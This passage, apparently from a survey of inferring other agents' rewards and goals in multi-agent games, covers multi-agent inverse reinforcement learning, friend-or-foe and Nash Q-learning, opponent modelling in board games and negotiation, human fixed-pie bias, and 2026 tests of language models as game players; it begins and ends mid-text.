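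These inequalities still leave many reward functions, so Lin and colleagues choose the most probable one under a prior. For each player's list of rewards rᵢ, the prior has a mean μᵢ, the observer's best guess, and a covariance matrix Σᵢ, which describes how uncertain the guesses are and which rewards are likely to be wrong together. For the cooperative strategy and for these two equilibria, the method minimises

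½ Σ (rᵢ − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (rᵢ − μᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the players, subject to the inequalities for the assumed concept. In other words, it changes the best guess as little as it can while still explaining the play. This is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

The method gives observed play a likelihood of 1 if it satisfies the inequalities and 0 if it doesn't. Lin and colleagues justify this by saying that adversarial and coordination equilibria are unique when they exist. The equilibrium values are unique, but more than one set of actions may produce them. In the coordination game with payoffs of 10, both players choosing A and both choosing B are coordination equilibria, so the payoffs alone don't make either one certain.

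The two remaining concepts are harder because no known linear conditions single out the equilibrium with the highest total value. For these, Lin and colleagues require the observed play to be an equilibrium, then favour rewards that give it a high total value and leave little room for improvement through cooperation.

### Results in grid games

Lin and colleagues tested every method except the adversarial one on two small grids. Two agents move at the same time, and each tries to reach its home square. If both try to enter the same square, they bounce back, except in the bottom row. The first to get home receives a reward of 1, discounted by the time taken, and the game ends. In the coordination version, the agents receive a reward only if both get home at the same moment. The agents have separate homes in the first grid and share one in the second, which also has barriers that block a move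 half the time.

The observer knew both agents' complete policies, the rules of movement and the solution concept. The table shows the error in the recovered rewards for the first grid, after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. An error of 0 means perfect recovery.

| How the agents played | Method with the matching assumption | Generic Nash method | Other agent treated as scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
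| Cooperative strategy | 0.0015 | 0.104 | 0.061 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.085 | 0.409 |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | 0.0013 | 0.089 | 0.287 |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.104 | 0.271 |

Treating the other agent as part of the environment did worst in the coordination game, because the reward there depends on both agents arriving together, while this method estimates a reward that depends only on the state and one agent's own action. The second grid gave similar results, with coordination errors of 0.026, 0.083 and 0.319.

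The comparison with the generic Nash method is harder to interpret. A coordination equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so the generic method's assumption was correct but less specific in that case. In the last row, the agents also played a Nash equilibrium, yet the generic method's error was as large as when they cooperated. Its errors therefore can't come only from a wrong assumption about how the agents relate. Lin and colleagues also gave their own methods strong prior information, such as that few events carry a reward, and they cite this as one reason for the good results. The table therefore combines the benefits of using the right solution concept and knowing more about the game.

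They also checked whether the recovered rewards were good enough to act on. For the cooperative strategy, they used one agent's recovered rewards to train a replacement for it, then paired the replacement with the original partner. In the first grid, the average squared shortfall in the pair's total value was 0.099 with the matching method, 0.197 with the generic Nash method and 0.223 with the scenery method. In the second grid, it was 0.00025 with the matching method and around 0.2 with the other two.

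In these tests, the observer knows what both agents would do in every state. Lin and colleagues also tried deleting the policies for some of the first grid's 72 states and assuming random moves there. Under the utilitarian Nash assumption, the error rose from 0 to 0.052 with one state's policy missing and to 0.116 with ten missing. A real observer would rarely see every state, so the near-perfect figures in the table are a best case.

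### Soccer and prior knowledge

Lin and colleagues tested the adversarial method on a simplified soccer game. Two players move around a board of 20 squares, and the one with the ball can carry it into the goal or shoot. Each player has its own belief about how likely a shot is to succeed from each square, and the observer has to recover these beliefs as part of the rewards. The game was zero-sum, but the observer assumed only an adversarial equilibrium.

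The researchers tried three prior means. The weakest encoded only that having the ball is good and not having it is bad. The medium one added that shooting or having the ball near the opponent's end is good, and the strongest also identified the squares directly in front of the goal. They combined each mean with one of two covariance matrices. The first treated the rewards as independent. The second linked related rewards, for instance based on the assumption that a player's chance of scoring depends only on where that player stands.

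An agent that used the recovered rewards then played 5,000 games against one that used the true rewards. The table shows how many games it won and lost when the ball changed hands in 40% of collisions. The rest were draws.

| Prior mean | Independent rewards: won / lost | Linked rewards: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0% / 32% | 20% / 25% |
| Medium | 5% / 30% | 25% / 25% |
| Strong | 15% / 31% | 25% / 25% |

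With linked rewards and at least a medium prior mean, the agent did as well as one that knew the true rewards. It never won with the weakest prior. All six cases used the same solution concept, so the right assumption about the agents' relationship was not nearly enough. Knowing which rewards were linked mattered more than a good initial estimate of their values.

The agent also did about as well as one using an older method designed for zero-sum games, provided the prior was informative. It never lost to an agent using the generic Nash method, but that method cannot use a prior of this kind, so the comparison was uneven.

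The adversarial assumption is weaker than a zero-sum one, but the priors built in much of the same conflict. Even the weakest prior mean gave one player 0.5 and the other −0.5 in each state, depending on who had the ball. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work if the observer didn't know the players were opponents. Lin and colleagues also didn't try the coordination method on the soccer players or the adversarial method on the grid games, which would have shown directly how much assuming the wrong relationship harms the results.

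### Whether play can reveal the solution concept

Lin and colleagues say the observer must know the solution concept in advance, because it "cannot be inferred or observed when provided the actions of the players". If the observer knows nothing about the rewards, this is easy to confirm for players who always do the same thing in the same state. Whatever they do, two very different games explain it perfectly:

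- In the first, both players lose 1 whenever either departs from the observed actions, and otherwise get 0. Their goals are identical, and the observed play is a coordination equilibrium.
- In the second, a player who departs alone pays 1 to the other, and otherwise both get 0. The game is zero-sum, and the observed play is an adversarial equilibrium.

More data of the same kind can't separate these games.

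The statement is too strong, though, for an observer who knows something about the rewards. Suppose an observer of the grid game knows that the agents care only about getting home. An agent that waits one step from home until the other is also one step away is delaying its own reward, unless the wait avoids a collision. This suggests that the reward depends on arriving together. The observer needs both the action and the knowledge about rewards to infer this.

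### Rewards that fail with new partners

Later methods replaced lists of rewards with neural networks, which can handle much larger games. An early example is *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). "Adversarial" refers to the training method, in which one network learns to tell real behaviour from imitations. The players need not be opponents. The method assumes that each player responds to the others with softmax-like choices, and it recovers a single reward function for each player. According to *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021), the method also requires the game to have only one equilibrium.

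Fu and colleagues showed that an observer can infer rewards that explain an equilibrium without solving the whole game. Their method takes one player at a time, keeps the other players' policies fixed as observed, and runs ordinary single-agent inverse reinforcement learning. They proved that the observed play is approximately a Nash equilibrium under the learned rewards. For one-shot games, they also proved that players who relearn their behaviour from these rewards end up close to an equilibrium of the original game. This second guarantee fails when players can affect each other's future states, as they usually can in a Markov game.

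The method still worked fairly well in a game where one agent tries to reach a landmark and another tries to push the first away. Neither player could gain more than about 0.07 by deviating from the learned behaviour, compared with 0.01 for the original players and 41 for random ones. However, the agent trying to reach the landmark ended up further from it, with a return of −6.5 instead of −3.8.

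Fu and colleagues' main warning is about what the learned rewards mean. They used the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a junction and each can swerve or go straight. The observer always saw driver 1 swerve and driver 2 go straight.

| Choices of drivers 1 and 2 | True rewards | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve, Swerve | 0, 0 | 0.255, −0.233 |
| Swerve, Straight | −1, 1 | 0.255, 0.267 |
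| Straight, Swerve | 1, −1 | −0.245, −0.233 |
| Straight, Straight | −10, −10 | −0.245, 0.267 |

The learned rewards explain the play perfectly, but they leave out the conflict between the drivers. Driver 1 seems to like swerving and driver 2 seems to like going straight, so both seem to get what they want. The learned rewards also leave out the penalty for crashing. If driver 2 meets a driver who never swerves, the true rewards favour swerving, which loses 1 instead of 10, but the learned rewards still favour going straight.

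The same problem can arise with a single agent, as with the woman who seemed to dislike standing still. A reward function can record which actions an agent took without capturing why, and it is then a poor guide when the situation changes, even if the only change is a new partner in a game.

Fu and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test. Let Rᵢ* be player i's true reward function and Rᵢ the learned one. For every policy π₋ᵢ that the other players might adopt, the best result that player i could achieve should be nearly the same under both:

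| max Rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − max Rᵢ*(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) | < ε,

where each maximum is over player i's own policies. One way to meet this standard is to watch the same player with many different partners. Another is to allow so few reward functions that only one fits.

They tried the second approach in a simulated auction in which four bidders compete for an item and the winner pays its own bid. One method learned a bidder's rewards as a flexible neural network. The other defined the reward as the value of the item minus the price paid, and learned only the value. They then reduced how much the rivals valued the item and calculated the bidder's average payoff at the new equilibrium.

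| How the bidder chose its strategy | Payoff against the original rivals | Payoff against the new rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copy of its old strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Learned neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Learned value of the item | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural network did no better against the new rivals than copying the old strategy did, so learning rewards had lost its main advantage. Learning only the item's value worked almost perfectly, but this approach assumes that bidders care only about the item and the price they pay. It couldn't represent a bidder who would pay to make a particular rival lose, so it would attribute that bidder's high bids to a high value for the item.

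### How errors build up over time

Freihaut and Ramponi, who used a stag hunt to show how little one equilibrium reveals in a single round, also proved that the problem can grow with the length of the game. Their measure is the Nash gap, the most that any player could gain by deviating. An observer can identify a true equilibrium perfectly, choose a reward function that fits it, and compute a new equilibrium from those rewards. In some games, this new equilibrium has a Nash gap in the original game of order

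1 / (1 − γ).

This is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, so it is the total discounted loss from a mistake that lowers the reward by 1 in every round forever. It equals 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. In their example, a single joint choice at the start determines which state the players enter next, so one wrong move can affect everything that follows. The observed equilibrium provides no information about the states it never reaches, and the fitted rewards can make a bad state look attractive.

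In principle, the observer could avoid this by keeping only reward functions that fit every equilibrium of the original game. But the observer would then have to find every equilibrium, and real players usually show only one.

Imperfect players are more helpful here, as in one-shot games, because they try every action at least occasionally. In Freihaut and Ramponi's simulations of simple games, rewards inferred from imperfect play didn't create new equilibria in which players always choose the same action. They were also more correlated with the true rewards than those inferred from exact Nash play.

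The observer also has to estimate both policies and how actions change the state. Freihaut and Ramponi assume that it can use a simulator to sample any joint action in any state, and that each player chooses every action with a probability of at least Δ. The number of samples that is then sufficient grows, up to logarithmic factors, in proportion to

γ² × R² × |S| × |A| × |B| / [(1 − γ)⁴ × ε² × Δ⁴],

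where R is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions each player has, and ε is the permitted Nash gap, measured in the game with softmax players. Halving ε requires four times as many samples, and halving Δ requires 16 times as many. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number by about 12,000. This is an upper bound, so a better method might need fewer.

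The dependence on Δ shows the drawback of relying on mistakes. The more consistently players choose their best actions, the rarer the other actions are and the longer it takes to measure their probabilities. Adding players would also raise the number of samples needed, because the number of joint actions grows quickly.

### What behaviour over time can add

Time makes inference harder in these ways, but it can also reveal preferences that don't show in a single round. A train passenger can't control whether other people talk, so their behaviour in their seat may not show whether they mind the talking, but their choice of carriage might.

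Suppose people talk 90% of the time in carriage A and 10% of the time in carriage B. The passenger chooses a carriage, then rides for one round and gets v if people talk and 0 if they don't. With a precision of 2 and γ = 0.9, the log-odds of choosing A are

2 × 0.9 × (0.9v − 0.1v) = 1.44v.

A passenger who likes conversation (v = 1) chooses A about 81% of the time, and one who dislikes it (v = −1) chooses A about 19% of the time. Each player's reward from the other's action was impossible to recover in the game with b, because players couldn't influence each other's actions. Here the passenger can do so indirectly, by choosing where to be.

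The observer might still be wrong, because the passenger may prefer the seats in carriage A. If the talkative group moves to carriage B and the passenger moves too, conversation becomes the better explanation.

Freihaut and Ramponi give conditions under which this kind of inference is certain to work. They consider rewards that split into two parts, one for each player's action:

R₁(s, a, b) = f(s, a) + g(s, b).

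The passenger's reward has this form. If the observer sees two games with the same rewards but different surroundings or a different policy for player 2, it gets two sets of equations. If enough of these equations are independent, they determine the rewards up to a constant. But if player 2 behaves the same way in both games, g cancels out, and the observer can recover only the average reward for each of player 1's actions, not how player 1's reward depends on what player 2 does.

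Many interesting rewards do not split this way. Arriving home together and crashing at a junction both depend on the combination of actions. In such cases, the observer can recover only the reward averaged over the other player's policy, as in one-shot games. Freihaut and Ramponi's theorem for this case compares player 1's behaviour against one opponent with its behaviour against another. It requires player 1's average rewards to be the same against both, which is demanding if player 1 cares what its opponent does.

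### Zero-sum games over time

An observer who assumes a zero-sum game needs to recover only one reward function, since player 2's rewards are the negatives of player 1's. Liao and colleagues, whose method for one-shot zero-sum games used the log-odds of each player's actions, extended it to Markov games with a fixed number of rounds. The log-odds now reveal differences in long-term value, Q, so the observer has to subtract the expected value of the future to get the reward in round h:

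r_h(s, a, b) = Q_h(s, a, b) − γ × E[V_{h+1}(s′)].

Here s′ is the next state and V_{h+1} is its value to player 1 under the players' policies. The method starts with the last round, where there is no future value to subtract, and works backwards.

With four actions per player, each state gives six equations, as in a one-shot game. A game with 72 states would give 432 equations per round, too few to determine 1,152 separate rewards. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that rewards, long-term values and the probabilities of moving between states are all linear functions of d known features. In soccer, the features might include who has the ball and how far it is from each goal. The long-term values in a round are unique exactly when d of that round's equations are independent. The round's rewards are unique if this is true of that round and every later one, because uncertainty about later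 rounds carries back to earlier ones.

As in one-shot games, the method returns a set of reward functions when there are too few independent equations, and halving the error takes four times as many recorded games. This rate holds only if players visit every state with some minimum probability in every round, which is unlikely in a large game. Liao and colleagues offer another way to estimate the policies, which assumes that behaviour in different states follows a common pattern. It doesn't need data from every state, but it guarantees accuracy only on average over the states that players tend to visit.

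The method still assumes that the players are opponents. If there are more equations than features, a false assumption may make the equations contradict each other, although badly chosen features could do the same. If there are only as many equations as features, nothing would reveal the mistake, as in the game with b.

Some methods use more than observed behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi note that *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, by Goktas and colleagues (2024), simplifies the problem by assuming that the observer can obtain samples of the rewards. Samples of both players' rewards from the same joint actions would show whether one player's gains tend to be the other's losses. A firm might have such data about its own divisions but would rarely have it about a competitor.

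## Learning other players' payoffs during play

A player often has to act before it knows what the other players want. Its mistakes reduce its reward, and its moves limit what it can learn. For example, someone who never makes an offer won't find out whether the other side would have accepted one. Many learning programs avoid part of the problem by assuming from the start that the other player is a partner or an enemy. Others try to work out the other player's payoffs from its rewards or its moves.

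### Friend, foe and equilibrium

Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method for a single agent. The agent keeps a table of the long-term value of each action in each state. After every action, it adjusts one entry towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the next state. With two players, the value depends on both actions, so player 1's update becomes

Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) ← (1 − α) × Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) + α × [r₁ + γ × V₁(s′)],

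where r₁ is player 1's reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and α sets the size of the adjustment.

A lone agent can set V(s′) to the value of its best action in s′. In a game, what player 1 gets in s′ also depends on player 2. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2003) describes several learning rules that use the same update but calculate V₁ differently.

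Suppose player 1 reaches a river. It can take the bridge or a longer path, and player 2 can open or close the gate on the bridge. The table shows player 1's long-term values.

| | Gate open | Gate closed |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 0 |
| Path | 4 | 4 |

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, gave one formula for each kind of player, and the designer has to say which kind the program faces:

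Friend: V₁(s) = max over a₁ and a₂ of Q₁(s, a₁, a₂)

Foe: V₁(s) = max over p of min over a₂ of Σ p(a₁) × Q₁(s, a₁, a₂).

The friend formula picks the best cell in the table, so the river is worth 10. In the foe formula, player 2 gives the worst possible reply to player 1's policy, p. If player 1 takes the bridge with probability p, it gets 4 + 6p on average when the gate is open and 4 − 4p when it is closed. The lower figure, 4 − 4p, is highest at p = 0, so player 1 takes the path and the river is worth 4.

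This difference also affects earlier choices. Suppose player 1 can either walk to the river or take a guaranteed reward of 6 and stop. If γ is 0.9, the river is worth 9 under the friend formula, so a program using that formula goes to the river. Under the foe formula the river is worth 3.6, so a program using that formula takes the 6.

Experience won't correct either program, because neither formula uses player 2's actual behaviour. If player 2 always closes the gate, the "friend" program will keep taking the bridge and getting 0. If player 2 always opens it, the "foe" program will still value the river at 4.

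In Claus and Boutilier's alternative, player 1 drops the assumption and predicts player 2's next action from how often player 2 has taken each action in the past, as in fictitious play. If player 2 has opened the gate 80% of the time, the bridge has an expected value of 8.

### What the enemy assumption buys

The foe formula comes from minimax-Q, an algorithm for zero-sum games introduced in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994). In these games, player 1 learns player 2's payoffs by learning its own. Littman compared minimax-Q with ordinary Q-learning, which treats the opponent as part of the environment, in an early version of the grid soccer game. Each program trained for a million steps against either random moves or another learner of the same design. The table shows the percentage of completed games each program won after training.

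| Program and training opponent | Against random moves | Against a hand-written program | Against a challenger trained to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random moves | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, same design | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random moves | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, same design | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

Ordinary Q-learning produces a policy that always makes the same move in the same situation, and in this game every such attack has a perfect defence. The Q-learning program scored 76.3% against the hand-written program only because it happened to learn a perfect defence against it. Minimax-Q should break even against any challenger once it has fully learned, so a million steps were not enough for it to learn fully.

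Minimax-Q's caution made it finish games more slowly against weak opponents. In 100,000 steps against random moves, the minimax-Q program trained on such moves completed 6,500 games, while the corresponding Q-learning program completed 11,300.

In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman acknowledged another flaw in the set-up. The opponent's behaviour affects which situations a learner encounters, so an uncooperative opponent can leave the learner badly prepared for the rest of the game.

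### Tracking the other player's rewards

If the other player may be neither a friend nor a foe, player 1 needs information about the other player's payoffs. In *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, Hu (1998) proposed keeping two tables, one for each player's values. Player 1 doesn't know player 2's payoff function in advance, but sees the reward player 2 receives after each move and uses it to update the second table. This method became Nash-Q, which Hu and Wellman (2003) developed further in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. Nash-Q sets the value of a state for each player to what that player would get in a Nash equilibrium of the two tables.

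At the river, the result depends on what player 2 wants:

| Player 2 gets 1 for | Equilibrium play | Value to player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the gate | Path, closed | 4 |
| Opening the gate | Bridge, open | 10 |
| Opening it if player 1 takes the bridge, or closing it if player 1 takes the path | Either of the above, or a mixture | 10 or 4 |

In the first row, the foe formula would also give 4, although player 2 is not hostile to player 1 and only prefers the gate closed. The third row has several equilibria, so player 1 can know both players' payoffs exactly and still not know what the river is worth. Shoham and colleagues point out that the players then need some outside way to agree on an equilibrium.

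Proofs that Nash-Q converges require its tables to describe, at every stage of learning, a game with either an outcome that is best for everyone or a saddle point, a kind of equilibrium typical of zero-sum games. Shoham and colleagues consider this condition extremely unlikely to hold in practice and hard to check in advance.

Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two grid games that violated these conditions. Nash-Q always converged in the first game, which had one set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which had three. Both players did better when at least one used Nash-Q than when both used single-agent Q-learning.

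In practice, a player often can't see the other player's payoffs. A buyer sees a seller's offers but not the seller's profit. In *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2011) studied repeated games in which players see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs. They argue that most leading algorithms do badly in some important games of this kind because the algorithms can't make profitable compromises, and that a player has to limit its losses and act on its current beliefs, but also take some risks.

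### Estimating an opponent's payoffs from its moves

When other players' rewards are hidden, a player can try to infer them from those players' moves. Albrecht and Stone call this utility reconstruction. It resembles inverse reinforcement learning, except that the player uses its estimate during the game.

An early example comes from board games such as checkers. Programs for these games look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces and available moves. The usual minimax search assumes that the opponent scores positions the same way. In *The M\* Algorithm*, Carmel and Markovitch (1994) instead tried to learn how many moves ahead the opponent looks and what weights it uses.

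Suppose the opponent could capture a piece but instead makes a move that leaves it with four more available moves than the capture would. If it looks only one move ahead, it must value a piece at no more than four available moves. But if it looks further ahead, it may have seen that it would immediately lose a piece in return, in which case little can be inferred about the weights from its choice. The program therefore finds the best weights for each search depth, adjusting them step by step until the fit stops improving. It then keeps the combination of depth and weights that best explains the opponent's moves.

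A model of the opponent's payoffs can change which move the program chooses. Suppose a safe move is worth 5 to the program, and a riskier one is worth 8 or 2, depending on the opponent's reply. A minimax program assumes the reply worth 2 and plays safe. If the model predicts that the opponent will prefer the reply worth 8 to the program, the program takes the risk, which is better on average than playing safe if the model is right more than half the time.

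In Carmel and Markovitch's experiments, the program needed only a few examples to learn a model that agreed almost perfectly with a fixed opponent, provided the program's features included all those the opponent used. They also showed that an inaccurate model could do harm, and described a more careful version of their method for cases where the size of the error has a known limit. *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) uses an opponent model that includes the opponent's own model of the player.

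The players in these games still have opposed goals, since only one can win. The program learns how the opponent judges a position, including any misjudgements. Other methods allow for a wider range of goals. According to Albrecht and Stone, Gal and colleagues modelled people in one-shot games as caring about a weighted mix of social factors, such as fairness and the players' combined welfare, and learned the weights from human play.

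### Using oneself as the model

In Self Other-Modeling, which Roberta Raileanu and colleagues introduced in 2018, an agent uses its own policy to infer another agent's hidden goal. The policy is a neural network that chooses actions based on the situation, the agent's own goal and its estimate of the other's goal. To form that estimate, the agent puts itself in the other's position and looks for the goal that would have made its own policy produce the action it saw.

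Suppose two agents are collecting red, blue and green coins, and one sees the other walk past a green coin to reach a blue one. If the observer would do this 80% of the time when its own colour was blue and 10% when it was green, the action favours blue over green as the other agent's colour by 8 to 1. The method adjusts its estimate gradually instead of applying Bayes' rule, but the reasoning is similar.

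Raileanu and colleagues tested goal inference in cooperative and competitive tasks. In the cooperative coin game, each agent knew only its own colour. Both agents were rewarded for coins in either agent's colour and penalised for coins in a colour that neither wanted, so an agent that worked out its partner's colour could collect those coins too. In a competitive task, agents gathered ingredients to make different items, and knowing the other's item helped an agent compete for scarce ingredients. Agents that used their estimates of the other's goal learned better policies in both kinds of task.

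These results don't show that an agent could discover whether the other was a partner or a rival. The agents learned their policies in the same game where they used them, so the relationship between their goals was already built into those policies. That relationship changes what an action reveals. In the coin game, an agent may pick up a red coin because its partner wants red. If each agent scored only for its own colour, the same action would be much stronger evidence that the agent itself wanted red. The method also assumes that the other agent behaves as the observer would in its place, so it may misread an agent that plans less well or has learned different habits.

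### Learning priorities in a negotiation

Negotiating programs face a mixed-motive version of the problem. A buyer and a seller may disagree about price but both want early delivery, and neither knows how much the other cares about each issue. Albrecht and Stone describe a method by Hindriks and Tykhonov that represents the opponent's payoff as a weighted sum over the issues:

u(bid) = w₁ × v₁(bid) + w₂ × v₂(bid) + …

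The weights measure how much each issue matters, and each v measures how good the bid is on that issue. The program lists a limited set of possible weights and shapes for v, then updates their probabilities after each bid. This update requires an assumption about how people bargain, and Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the opponent starts by asking for roughly its ideal deal and then gradually concedes. A hypothesis becomes more probable if the value it assigns to the bid is close to what the opponent is expected to demand at that stage.

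Say a seller offers early delivery at a high price, at a stage when the buyer expects the seller to ask for a deal worth 0.9 to itself. The table compares three hypotheses that start out equally likely. The calculation assumes that the difference between the expected and actual value is a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Hypothesis about the seller | Value of this bid to the seller | Probability after the bid | Probability if the buyer considers only the first two |
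|---|---|---|---|
| Cares mostly about price, wants late delivery | 0.8 | 48% | 94% |
| Cares mostly about delivery, wants it late | 0.2 | 3% | 6% |
| Cares mostly about price, wants early delivery | 1.0 | 48% | Not considered |

A buyer who assumes that the seller must want late delivery becomes almost certain that the seller has just made a concession, and may offer a higher price in return. Considering the third hypothesis would show the buyer that the seller may have given up nothing. Hindriks and Tykhonov's method can represent this possibility because it allows for values that rise, fall or peak in the middle. A program limited to opposed preferences could not find the shared interest, however many bids it received.

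### People who expect opposed interests

In a 1990 study of how negotiators see each other, Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie found that most began by wrongly assuming that the other side's interests were completely opposed to their own. Researchers call this the fixed-pie assumption, because it treats negotiation as dividing a fixed amount. Negotiators who learned more about the other side's interests early on tended to earn more.

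In a simplified version of such a task, an employer and a job candidate negotiate over salary and city, and both can lose points because of the assumption.

| Agreement | Employer's points | Candidate's points |
|---|---|---|
| Low salary | 40 | 0 |
| Middle salary | 20 | 20 |
| High salary | 0 | 40 |
| London | 20 | 20 |
| Half the week in each city | 10 | 10 |
| Paris | 0 | 0 |

The two sides disagree about salary, but both want London. If each thinks the other wants Paris, they may settle on the middle salary and split the week between the cities, which gives them 30 points each. The middle salary with London would give them 40 each. They may never notice the loss, because they expected to compromise.

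In 1996 Thompson and Dennis Hrebec published a meta-analysis of 32 negotiation experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Negotiators failed to recognise a compatible interest about half the time. About a fifth of the time, they settled for an outcome that both sides liked less than another available one.

These figures come from tasks that experimenters designed to include an issue on which both sides agreed. They measure how often people miss a shared interest, but not how often real negotiations contain one. Expecting opposition would do less harm where interests usually are opposed.

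Later research also suggests that not every missed agreement comes from the initial assumption. Kathleen O'Connor and Peter Carnevale showed in 1997 that some negotiators deliberately hide a shared interest. A candidate who wants London, as the employer does, can pretend to prefer Paris, then appear to concede in exchange for a higher salary. An employer who assumed that all interests were opposed would be easy to fool in this way, because they would already expect the candidate to want Paris.

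In 2007, Richard Larrick and George Wu offered another explanation for why people underestimate how much there is to share, based on studies of bargaining over price. Suppose a seller would accept any price above 60. A buyer who thinks the minimum is 50 offers 50, is refused, and learns that the guess was too low. If the buyer instead thinks the minimum is 70 and offers that, the seller accepts, and the buyer doesn't find out that a lower offer would have worked. Even if buyers' first guesses are right on average, the errors that remain after bargaining will mostly be overestimates of the seller's minimum. This one-sided feedback can't explain why people assume there is little to share before they start bargaining, but it may help explain why they keep assuming it. The foe formula has a similar effect at the river, because a program that stays away from the river never observes the gate open.

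### Language models as players

Several studies from 2026 tested language models as players in games. They mainly measured success, predictions of actions, beliefs and equilibrium play, not whether a model had correctly inferred another player's goal.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, October 2026) gives the most detailed diagnosis. Models played 50-round matches of matching pennies, presented as hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wins a round if the two actions are the same. The opponents were programs with known rules, so the researchers could compare a model's predictions with the opponent's true probability of each action. For some opponents, they could also check the model's reports of what the opponent believed about the model.

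Winning was poor evidence that a model understood its opponent. One model trained by reinforcement learning won an average of 38 points per match as seeker against an opponent that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones. Against the language model GPT-5.4, it lost about 9 points as seeker and 18 as hider.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of good moves. Against an opponent that models how simpler players learn, its average result as seeker rose from −13.5 to +2.3, and as hider from −14.4 to −1.2. A version that also learned to write out its reasoning about the opponent improved in both roles. But that version's predictions on six recorded matches had an average squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 from always giving each action a probability of 50%.

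Training the model on the opponent's action probabilities worked much better, as long as the prompt stated the opponent's type and settings. In one test, leaving out this information raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Omitting it from half the training examples made this increase smaller, though not for every type of opponent.

GPT-5.4 was similarly better at using information than at inferring it. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true beliefs, it chose the best action 96% of the time, up from 67%, over 54 decisions. In a separate test, it had to infer those beliefs from the history of play, and its reports were less accurate than making the same guess every time. They did not test whether models could infer the opponent's payoffs, which follow from the rules of hide-and-seek.

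A broader test covers games with different relations between the players' goals. The MindGames organisers and participating teams, in *MINDGAMES* (2026), published in May, report a 2025 competition with 944 agents from 76 teams. One division was for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other had no size limit. The agents played four games:

| Game | How the players' goals relate |
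|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Two players with opposed goals divide troops among battlefields |
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | Three players with mixed motives exchange messages before each choice |
| Codenames | Partners give and interpret one-word clues, in competition with another pair |
| Secret Mafia | A secret minority tries to eliminate the other players, who try to identify it |

The ratings measured success in the games and didn't directly score what an agent had inferred about the others. Secret Mafia comes closest to testing inferences about goals, because most players don't know who is on their side. But its rankings were the least trustworthy, because some agents made many invalid moves and an agent could do well by avoiding errors that its opponents made. The rankings for Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma were easier to interpret, but in those games the players know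 the payoffs from the rules.

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) studied agents that don't know the payoffs. Each agent sees everyone's actions but only its own payoffs, which vary at random around an average. It draws one hypothesis about the other player's strategy and one about its own payoffs, favouring those that fit the evidence, then follows the plan that would work best if both were true. Kang proved that these agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof assumes, as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does, that each agent's beliefs give some weight to the strategy the other really uses. It excludes games such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, which have no equilibrium without randomisation.

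Planning ahead is important because an agent's current move can change how its partner plays later. For example, an agent might play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Each player gets −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −3 for mutual defection. An agent that predicts only the next move will defect, because that gives 0 instead of −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that considers the whole future will cooperate, because its total discounted payoff is −10 if it always cooperates and −27 if it always defects.

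Kang tested both approaches with Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model, playing against copies of itself in five repeated games. The results matched the theory. Agents that predicted one move ahead could reach an equilibrium of a single round, and agents that planned further ahead could also sustain equilibria that depend on future rewards. Neither kind of agent estimates the other player's payoffs.

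## Finding out whether goals are shared

In the game with b, watching the players could not show whether they shared goals, however long an observer watched, because b did not affect either player's choices. To find out whether agents share goals, an observer needs to see them with different partners, payoffs, or surroundings, or while they are still learning.

### Changing the partners

Suppose a cook often leaves the oven free when working with a baker. The cook may want to help, or may prefer the stove. Let r be the cook's own gain from leaving the oven free, and λ the weight the cook puts on a colleague's gain. If the baker gains 2 from a free oven and the cook chooses with a precision of 2, the log-odds of the cook leaving it free are 2 × (r + 2λ). A salad maker gains nothing from a free oven, so with that colleague the log-odds are 2r.

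| Cook's attitude | r | λ | Leaves oven free with the baker | Leaves oven free with the salad maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | −0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| Indifferent | 0.5 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Spiteful | 1.5 | −0.5 | 73% | 95% |

The three cooks behave identically with the baker, but the salad maker's shifts show which is which.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this idea to Markov games. In a group of n agents, agent i's reward is

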